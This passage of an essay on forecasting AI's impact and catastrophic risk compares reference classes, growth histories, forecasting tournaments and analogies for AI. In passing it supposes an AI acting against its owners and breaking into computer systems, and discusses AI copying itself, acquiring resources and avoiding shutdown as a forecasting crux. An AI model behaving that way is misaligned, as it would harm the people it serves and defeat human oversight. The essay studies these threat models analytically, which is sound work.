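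The main remaining dispute is whether strong AGI is close. The three signatories who worked on *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a lab, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

AI has already progressed faster than some of the forecasts both sides agreed on. They thought AI might match experts on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, by 2027 or 2028. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70% with the standard one. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI has since solved major open problems in optimization, so that forecast already looks wrong, at least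 for mathematics. Their forecast that AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029 may hold up better.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2025 guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds better versions of itself, which then do the same. Narayanan repeated the point in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), saying that the framework holds unless something like this causes a sudden break. He doubts that recursive self-improvement would lead straight to superintelligence, because some obstacles, such as clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years, lie outside the lab.

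Kapoor and Narayanan made the other concession in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They explain that slow diffusion is an argument about the economy and doesn't protect us from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For that protection, they rely on defenders having good tools too. Slow diffusion doesn't seem to protect us from an AI that acted against its owners either. Such an AI could break into a computer system this year even if most companies needed until 2050 to reorganise around AI.

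### The same history can predict an explosion

Robin Hanson also studies the history of technology, but over a much longer period, estimating how long the world economy took to double in each era.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up from the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If another transition brought a speed-up of similar size, the economy would double every three months (15 years divided by 60) or even every 20 days (15 years divided by 280). At the slower of these rates, it would grow 16-fold in a year. Hanson has suggested that machine intelligence could cause such a transition.

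This is thin evidence, since there have been only two such transitions and the figures for foraging rest on rough guesses about ancient populations. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss it as fantasy, because their reference class also includes the Industrial Revolution. The gains from steam came 60 years after Watt's patent, which was most of a lifetime but only a fifteenth of the time a farming economy took to double. A lag equal to a fifteenth of today's doubling time would be one year.

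Which of these two timescales applies to AI depends on who does the adapting. Factory owners, workers and lawmakers had to learn how to use steam and electricity, and people don't learn much faster now than they did then. If people also have to reorganise the economy around AI, 40 years is a sensible guess. If AI can do most of the reorganising itself, the speed of human learning no longer limits the change, and Hanson's numbers become more plausible. We can't tell from either history which will happen.

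Even economists who study ordinary productivity can compare AI to several types of technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made people more productive, but once everyone had one, growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it kept leading to new inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive. Someone who compares AI to the light bulb will therefore expect a temporary rise in growth. But if AI is like the microscope and also speeds up the research that improves AI, growth could keep accelerating.

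### Naming the method instead of saying "outside view"

Hanson could say that he takes the outside view, and so could Narayanan and Kapoor, even though their forecasts are opposite, so we don't learn much from the label. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term. After reading the research on skilled forecasters, he had once urged people to take the outside view much more often. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he quotes someone who said that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because if AGI had taken off many times before, we could use the record of those cases to help predict the next one.

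He wanted people to name the method they were actually using. His suggested replacements include reference class forecasting, analogy, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, correcting for a known bias, and the "anti-weirdness heuristic" (distrusting a claim because it sounds strange).

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use electricity as an analogy backed by a mechanism. They would be doing reference class forecasting if they listed every general-purpose technology that met a fixed rule and reported how long each took to raise productivity. Hanson extrapolates a trend. Someone who calls *AI 2027* science fiction without giving a further argument is using the anti-weirdness heuristic.

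The questions to ask depend on the method. For an analogy, we can ask whether the same cause is at work in both cases. For a trend, we can ask what has kept it going and whether that will last. If someone defers to experts, we can check how well those experts have predicted similar things. The phrase "outside view" makes it easy to skip these questions, because it gives the prestige of Kahneman's textbook story to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. It can still remind people to look up what happened to others who tried something similar, but "find the base rate" is a clearer reminder.

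### When "AI is different" is a fair reply

When someone cites a precedent, believers in AI risk often reply that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a May 2026 guest post on a blog, argues that this reply lets them escape any precedent. According to the post, they place superintelligence outside every reference class, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way their argument requires. No evidence about existing AI can then count against them. The author thinks this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

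The post also argues that arguments of this kind have a poor record. Even with full archives, historians still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should expect to do worse at predicting a system that doesn't exist yet. The post quotes Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued for years about questions such as "the working class" versus "the people" and missed things that mattered more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange.

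A commenter that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent replied that this doubt applies equally to anyone confident that AI will resemble past technologies. That seems right. If we know too little to say that AI will break the pattern, we may also know too little to say that it won't.

Another reader accepted that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but thought it a poor guide to some other questions, such as whether AI will automate all the mental work that people do. Electricity, television and telephones did not, but nobody had a clear account of how they could have. AI companies are trying to build systems that do, so these earlier technologies provide little evidence about whether AI will.

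The post's criticism is right about some claims. For example, "A superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle" doesn't specify an obstacle or a way around it, and no observation could refute it. But "this case is different" can be a good reply if the speaker says what the difference is, how it changes the outcome, and what would show the claim to be wrong.

Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, but AI can help a company plan its own reorganisation. Reorganising was the slow part of electrification, so the benefits of AI should come sooner. This prediction is probably wrong if, in 2032, the heaviest users of AI are changing no faster than companies did when they bought computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could already reply that planning is not the hard part. They point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm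 from the delay is obvious. If laws and disagreements between organisations cause most of the delay, better plans won't help much.

The normal technology view has to pass the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, and that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". The first point is reasonable because their thesis is about what happens after a model leaves the lab. But then evidence about adoption has to be able to count against it. They partly accept this, and call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track.

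### What the evidence from 2026 shows

*But AI is Different* also says that current systems show no recursive self-improvement. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and it thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This suggests some self-improvement, though not full self-improvement, because people still ran the research. Believers had predicted this, and METR could have found otherwise, so the believers' view was more testable than the post claimed.

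METR reported a second acceleration the same month, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay's expectation that AI's role in AI research would grow only gradually, though we cannot tell from a lower loss how much more useful a model is.

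Other evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In August 2026, two case studies gave early evidence that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*. Narayanan's team also measured the reliability of models released over about two years. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail at any task 30% of the time. Only the first is reliable enough for a company to safely give it some work. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but Narayanan reports that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

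The job figures are mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Derek Thompson's finding that in spring 2026, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that almost no radiologists would be left within five years, but there are now more of them. Narayanan says the number of human translators has stayed about the same, although AI translation was almost as good as theirs nearly a decade ago. Writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, so most of the job remains when coding gets faster.

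More recent figures are less reassuring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They name AI as a possible cause and say the gap comes from companies not hiring, which wouldn't show up in layoff figures. Revelio Labs found in October that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At that rate, call centres would take about 36 years to lose half their workers, which is close to the timetable for electrifying factories. But early figures can't rule out a faster decline later, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly.

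None of these job figures tests the AI Futures Project's main claim. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the first signs would appear inside a few companies that employ a tiny share of the workforce, and radiologists might still be in demand then. METR could look for such signs at Anthropic because the company gave it internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't fully check the finding most relevant to the dispute.

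## Turning rival reference classes into a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no useful reference class exists for the risk of catastrophe from AI. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several anyway and calculates the probability each one implies. If both sides could accept the result of such a calculation, they could stop arguing over which reference class to use.

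The usual alternative is to tell a story about how AI takes over. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories convey dangers well but are a bad way to predict the future, because most are far too specific to be probable. Using a historical rate doesn't require guessing the details.

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that such AI would end up controlling. That share could be large without being bad for people, for instance if the AI managed the resources on their behalf.

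A class qualified only if the arrival of superhuman AI could plausibly belong to it and there was some way to measure how often things went badly. The table shows the classes Freitas-Groff used for extinction, with estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What counts as a catastrophe | Range of estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals of a much more capable species | Another species goes extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
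| Inventions that seemed threatening | Humans go extinct | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | An incident kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Humans go extinct | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, is relevant only to control of resources. Depending on the measure, these organisations control between 4.7% and 50% of what people have.

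Freitas-Groff found that the chance of extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and AI's share of resources anywhere from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff intends these figures as a starting point that readers should adjust using other arguments. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one average looks wrong. The average forecast of AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, which is below the lowest forecast that went into it, 34.3%.

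### How the choice of members changes the rate

The estimates vary most for the classes where it is least clear what to count. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only member of the class of much more capable species. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so counting all great apes means dividing by eight, which gives about 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species lowers the rate to about 0.1%.

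All three rates are based on the same mammoth deaths. To choose among them, we have to decide whether the arrival of superhuman AI is like the arrival of humans or of clever animals generally, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about that.

The 50% figure also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many species died out, but they all faced the same newcomer, so they amount to one case of a more capable species arriving, not hundreds. The extinctions were also spread over about 36,000 years. Freitas-Groff assumed AI would act faster than humans did and used estimates of computing speed to convert human time into AI time, which adds another judgment to the estimate.

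The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as which cases the class includes. The product class covers cars, drugs and meat, and some of the car recalls involved no risk of death. Its estimates range from about one in five billion to 58.5%, depending on the product and on how serious a defect must be to count.

Even people who agreed on every class and every rate could get very different answers, depending on how they averaged the rates. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%. Freitas-Groff also used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the root. Here that gives about 1%, because very low estimates pull it down much further. Across all the extinction classes, the ordinary average gives about 4% and the geometric mean of the odds about 0.03%, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

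### An example with invented counts

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the plain frequency is zero. But a frequency of zero in a handful of cases doesn't show that something is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem:

estimated chance = (events + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule treats every possible rate as equally likely before we look at any cases. With no cases, it gives 1/2, and the estimate moves toward the observed frequency as cases accumulate. The counts in this table are invented to illustrate the rule.

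| Invented reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 1,000 | 0 | 1/1,002, or about 0.1% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | 10 | 0 | 1/12, or about 8% |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | 1 | 1 | 2/3, or about 67% |

Even though nothing went wrong in either of the first two classes, the second estimate is about 80 times the first, only because ten cases are too few to move the estimate far from where it started. The 67% is even less informative, since the rule would have given 50% before any species were counted.

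Freitas-Groff used a similar rule for past inventions, adding 0.5 to the events and 1 to the cases. With the hypothetical counts, this rule would roughly halve the first two estimates and raise the third to 75%. Both rules are defensible, but when a class has few cases, the estimate depends heavily on what we assumed before counting.

Suppose Maya, Tom and Lena accept the counts and Laplace's rule, and agree to average the probabilities from the invention and species classes. They disagree only about how much weight to give each class.

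| | Weight on inventions | Weight on species | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 90% | 10% | about 7% |
| Tom | 50% | 50% | about 33% |
| Lena | 10% | 90% | about 60% |

The inventions add almost nothing to any of these averages, so each person's answer is close to two thirds of the weight they put on species. A final answer below 1% requires a species weight below about 1.4%. If Maya and Lena argue about their weights, they will be arguing about whether superhuman AI is more like an invention or a new species, which they disagreed about before they counted anything.

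The same thing happens with the real figures. Freitas-Groff, relying partly on intuition, gave the most weight to the species class, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The averages for the first two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

Freitas-Groff considers the objection that this is just reference class tennis, and offers three replies. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and we can at least see which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. The last reply is the best, because Lena can now see that her 60% depends almost entirely on one comparison and can examine it. The reply about the spread is weaker, because the spread depends on which classes somebody happened to think of. If Freitas-Groff had added five more kinds of natural disaster as separate classes with equal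 weight, the averages would have dropped without any new evidence about AI.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Some collections of precedents can't give a rate. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) lists historical parallels for thirteen ways superhuman AI could go wrong. For the danger that a more capable party takes control, its examples include Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies, and the Bolsheviks, who quietly took over telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in Petrograd in 1917. A more recent case is the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman was chief executive again within five days.

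One danger is that people come to depend on a system too much to switch it off. This has happened with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It dates from 1989 and has no built-in security. Mistakes and attacks have cut off or diverted large amounts of traffic many times, but nobody can turn the protocol off and replace it without stopping the internet.

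These cases are a good answer to the claim that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, and one such case is enough to show that formal power sometimes fails.

But Miller set out to find precedents in which a similar pattern had already caused serious harm. Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection by outcome, and it prevents the list from showing how often the harm occurs. Suppose a doctor interviews 30 people hospitalized after falling off ladders. The doctor may learn a lot about how people fall, but can't learn from the interviews how dangerous ladders are, because 30 falls would be alarming if people in the town had climbed ladders 100 times that year and unremarkable if they had climbed them 100,000 times.

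Miller concludes that "again and again" the losers had let a more capable force inside their defences. Such a list can't support this claim about frequency, because we would also need the cases where people let a stronger party in and came to no harm, or fought it off. For example, Miller cites the European conquest of Africa as a precedent, but Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In a reply to a reader, Miller agreed that the article would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

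A historian could decide in advance which cases to count, such as every European expedition of fewer than 1,000 soldiers against a state of more than a million people between 1450 and 1900, and then look up how each one ended. That would give a real base rate for expeditions, but someone would still have to argue that superhuman AI is like an expedition.

Selection by outcome can also make the record look too reassuring. If a past invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so any history people write will contain no invention that caused human extinction. The record is still some evidence of safety, because if inventions had often killed half of humanity, the survivors could have written about it. But it is weaker evidence about extinction than a thousand safe inventions would suggest.

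The species class has a similar problem if humans are its only member, since people think of humans as the example largely because of what humans did to other animals. Dividing by the number of ape species is a crude way to correct for this.

### What would make a reference class good enough

In a 2024 online discussion of analogies for AI, one participant suggested that analogies and reference classes lie on a spectrum, and that a comparison's place on it depends on how easily someone can propose a rival. If rivals are easy to find, people are exchanging analogies, even if they call them reference classes. On this view, the less controversial a reference class is, the better. The class of textbook teams in Kahneman's story does well by this standard because it has no obvious rival.

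However, people can agree that a case belongs to a class and still disagree about whether that matters. Freitas-Groff says that inventions are perhaps the class to which superhuman AI most obviously belongs, but the class got little weight in the overall estimate. Critics can say that earlier inventions had no aims of their own, just as Ana's insurer could say that classing her by age leaves out her driving course. For a class to be good, people therefore need to agree both that the case belongs to it and that it doesn't leave out a feature that would change the rate.

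None of the classes in Freitas-Groff's study meets the second condition. Asteroids don't make plans, mammoths didn't build the humans who hunted them, and contaminated meat is a very different kind of defect from an AI with the wrong goals. Existing AI systems are the closest in kind to superhuman AI, but none has killed anything like 8 billion people, so Freitas-Groff had to extrapolate from much smaller incidents and calls the result tenuous.

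Controversy is also an imperfect test, because people with something at stake can dispute any class. A driver who wants cheaper insurance can find a reason to be put in a safer group. One remedy is to make people choose the class before they know its rate. That works for car accidents but is hard to do for AI, since anyone who proposes the species class already knows that the mammoths went extinct.

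We can find better reference classes for narrower questions. For example, we have thousands of records of how long companies took to adopt new software, and few people would object to using them to predict how quickly companies will adopt the next program. But we have no comparable records to help us predict whether a superhuman AI would try to stop people from switching it off, and we also need to answer that question to forecast a catastrophe.

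### Whether discussion narrows the gap

If counting can't settle the weights, perhaps discussion can. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tested this twice.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The participants discussed threats to humanity for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

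Some critics blamed a lack of time and of good advocates, so the institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

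The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
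| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap, and some of the narrowing had other causes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one person out of 22 cited a base rate, having gained a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose.

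Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But they started from different reference classes. According to the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These resemble the two classes that Maya and Lena could not agree how to weight.

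One concerned participant wrote that different reference classes suggest different starting points, so people should doubt any extremely confident one. Another, summarising the sceptics' case, placed arguments for AI risk in the reference class of long chains of reasoning with no direct evidence, and said such chains are often wrong.

The researchers also asked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

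Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore think any finding that would seriously worry them is unlikely, so the expected change in their estimate is small even if the finding would be dramatic.

Some answers would probably widen the gap. One question asked whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this would not change their view at all. One concerned participant, whose estimate was 30%, would lower it to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Both sides expected the researchers not to change their minds, so the most likely result was more disagreement.

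The study has its own selection problem. The institute chose sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and looked for concerned participants who would put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. This selection created most of the initial gap, and people with strong views may be unusually hard to persuade. A reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been picked for scepticism and had hardly changed their forecasts either. That is a fair reply, though those superforecasters had spent less time on AI.

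Participants in such projects may not usually be this stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other disputes whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run a study together to test their claims, which nobody can do yet for claims about 2100.

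We also can't yet settle the matter by trusting whichever group predicts better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that were resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that the questions about 2030 will help show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. Even then, it will be unclear how far skill at such questions carries over to predicting a catastrophe decades away.

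Events may be changing people's forecasts more than debate did. In spring 2026 the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June, the two groups gave similar answers to a less extreme question. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

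Experts in that survey also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The questions and most of the participants differed from those in the 2023 study, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the old gap has closed. But they suggest that a single expert's estimate can depend heavily on how capable AI becomes in the next few years, which people will be able to observe without first agreeing on a reference class.

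## How to tell whether an analogy is carrying the argument

People who can't agree on a reference class often fall back on a single vivid comparison. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued that debates about AI risk should rely on such comparisons much less. He listed ten examples. Stuart Russell likened building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton likened an AI takeover to nuclear war, and others used octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett thinks these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI would behave, yet leave listeners feeling that they have a model of it. He thinks this can happen even when the speaker only meant to illustrate a point.

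One of Barnett's examples comes from the interview in which Ajeya Cotra compared AI to Coca-Cola. She also compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but might tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, which usually grows up friendly. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a careful upbringing can fail. But it doesn't show that AI training is likely to fail, and for that purpose he sees no reason to prefer the chimpanzee to the retriever.

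Barnett makes the same complaint about the comparison to evolution. Evolution favoured apes that passed on their genes, yet humans don't spend their lives trying to pass on as many as possible. Some people conclude from this that AI training will also produce goals nobody intended. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to the way one person learns over a lifetime, which often works quite well.

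Barnett also sees a double standard. Cotra rejects the comparison between AI and Google Maps because engineers wrote that program on purpose, whereas nobody writes down how a modern AI should behave. Barnett agrees, but wants people to examine the chimpanzee analogy just as critically.

### What Barnett's readers replied

Some readers defended analogies as a quick way to find out where people disagree. If one person says "chimpanzee" and another says "retriever", they probably disagree about whether training changes an animal's character or only its behavior. Another reader said the chimpanzee is a useful answer to people who assume that AI will turn out moral if we treat it as good parents treat a child. Barnett replied that appearances can deceive, but that he had seen no strong evidence that they do in this case. Both points seem right. The chimpanzee is a counterexample to the claim that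 good treatment always works, but we need evidence about AI to say how often it would work.

Other readers thought Barnett was using analogies too. He had described future AIs as "born directly into our society", filling human roles and befriending hundreds of millions of people, and called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. One reader pointed out that "straightforward" relies on the image of moving in a straight line, and that Barnett had not explained why progress should look like that. Another said the passage is reassuring because "born" makes us think of children, and that if it had started with alien minds, the prospect of them being everywhere and befriending us would sound alarming.

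Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to evoke a picture, not to argue for anything, and added a note to the post to make this clearer. Part of the passage also holds without the reference to children, since he expects people to inspect AIs and select the ones they want. But the exchange shows that a writer can depend on a comparison without saying "AI is like X", which makes the comparison harder for readers to notice and challenge.

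Another reply was that we should judge the point someone is making with an analogy, not the thing they compare AI to. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody minds that the two are mostly different. Barnett agreed in principle but complained that people object selectively. He gets more resistance for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he would expect for comparing it to aliens, which nobody has ever observed.

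The most practical suggestion was to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain the choice. Someone who prefers the chimpanzee analogy to the dog analogy could grant that AI companies select for good behaviour, much as breeders spent many generations selecting dogs that get along with people, but point out that breeders could watch adult dogs, while companies can't yet watch an AI far more capable than they are. The explanation gives a critic a specific claim to dispute. The pairing helps only if the rival is a serious one. When a reader pointed out that Cotra's interviewer had offered Google Maps as an alternative, Barnett replied that few well-informed optimists think of AI that way any more.

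### Whether comparisons change people's minds

Most people can come up with their own comparison. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". The researchers identified 20 main metaphors in the 11,790 valid answers. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 2% chose an animal. One person in that group compared AI to teaching a dog tricks and another to a tame wolf, a pair close to Barnett's choice between a retriever and a chimpanzee.

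Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Demographics and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and measures of how warm, competent and human-like each one made AI sound raised this to 21%. They warn that the data can't show whether the metaphors influence trust. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

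Experiments can separate these possibilities, but the best-known experiment is disputed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had people read a short text about rising crime in an invented city. The text called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others. When they chose the best response from a list, 42% of the "beast" readers picked a form of enforcement, such as more street patrols, compared with 31% of the "virus" readers.

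In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) report four follow-up experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that simply called crime a problem, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's views beforehand. The metaphor made no difference, even in the last experiment, which had enough participants to detect a small effect. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the text used.

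In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded that people's understanding of one policy option had changed since 2011, and that another laboratory's data did show an effect of the metaphor once they accounted for people's existing attitudes to crime. Even if they are right, an effect that appears only after such adjustments is probably not large. Across 91 experiments on political topics, metaphors shifted people's views by an average of about 0.11 standard deviations. The average was 0.04 when the experiment varied only a few metaphorical words, and 0.22 when the comparison shaped the whole message.

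The results for AI look similar to those for crime. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. This kind of difference in wording had little or no immediate effect on their views. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. What the text was about mattered more than its wording. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure could still have an effect that one sitting doesn't.

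Bigger differences in presentation do seem to matter. In a US survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as a form of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read a short story about harm from AI. Stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that described a hypothetical future event. The post advises people who want to increase concern to use analogies that are easy to imagine. Barnett would probably think this advice leads to the problem he describes, since a vivid story can still be unlikely.

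Hearing an argument for AI risk doesn't always make people more worried. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports on polls of about 570 people, most of whom estimated the chance of catastrophe before and after reading one argument. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy and the results very confusing.

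These experiments suggest that a passing metaphor does little to change opinion and that a vivid story can change it more. None of them measured whether listeners come away with a false model of AI, which is Barnett's main criticism.

### Five tests

We can test an analogy without knowing how it affects an audience. Each of these tests can mislead if we apply it mechanically.

We can test an analogy by deleting it and seeing what support is left for the claim. If the claim is as strong as before, the analogy was only an illustration, and attacking it doesn't weaken the claim. For example, AI Impacts lists an argument that needs no analogy. People who broadly agree about what is good today might choose very different things if they had much more power, and AI may give some of them that power. A critic has to challenge one of these steps, for example by objecting that the argument applies to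 anything that empowers people. We should also delete words that bring the analogy back, such as "born" or "species". An argument that depends on its analogy can still be worth following up. Without the comparison to morphine, Schaumann would have had no reason to test meperidine as a painkiller.

The next test is to replace the source with one that is equally close and see whether the conclusion flips. If a retriever is as much like AI as a chimpanzee is, but leads to the opposite conclusion, then the choice of animal determined the conclusion. It is hard to decide what counts as equally close, though. A critic can always find some source that gives the opposite answer, and if the match is loose, the two sides are only trading comparisons that favor them, which is known as reference class tennis.

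So it is important to name the shared feature that causes the outcome. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, Boaz Barak similarly suggests replacing "AI is like X" with "this aspect of AI is like X". If the speaker can name the feature, we can check whether AI has it. If not, the resemblance may be as irrelevant to the outcome as the air freshener in Rosa's car.

However, some analogies are useful because of the differences between the things compared. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Hatz found that many don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, or draw lessons from failed plans. For instance, someone who wants to copy nuclear inspections soon notices that AI is digital and hard to detect, and so learns what an AI inspector would need to be able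 to do.

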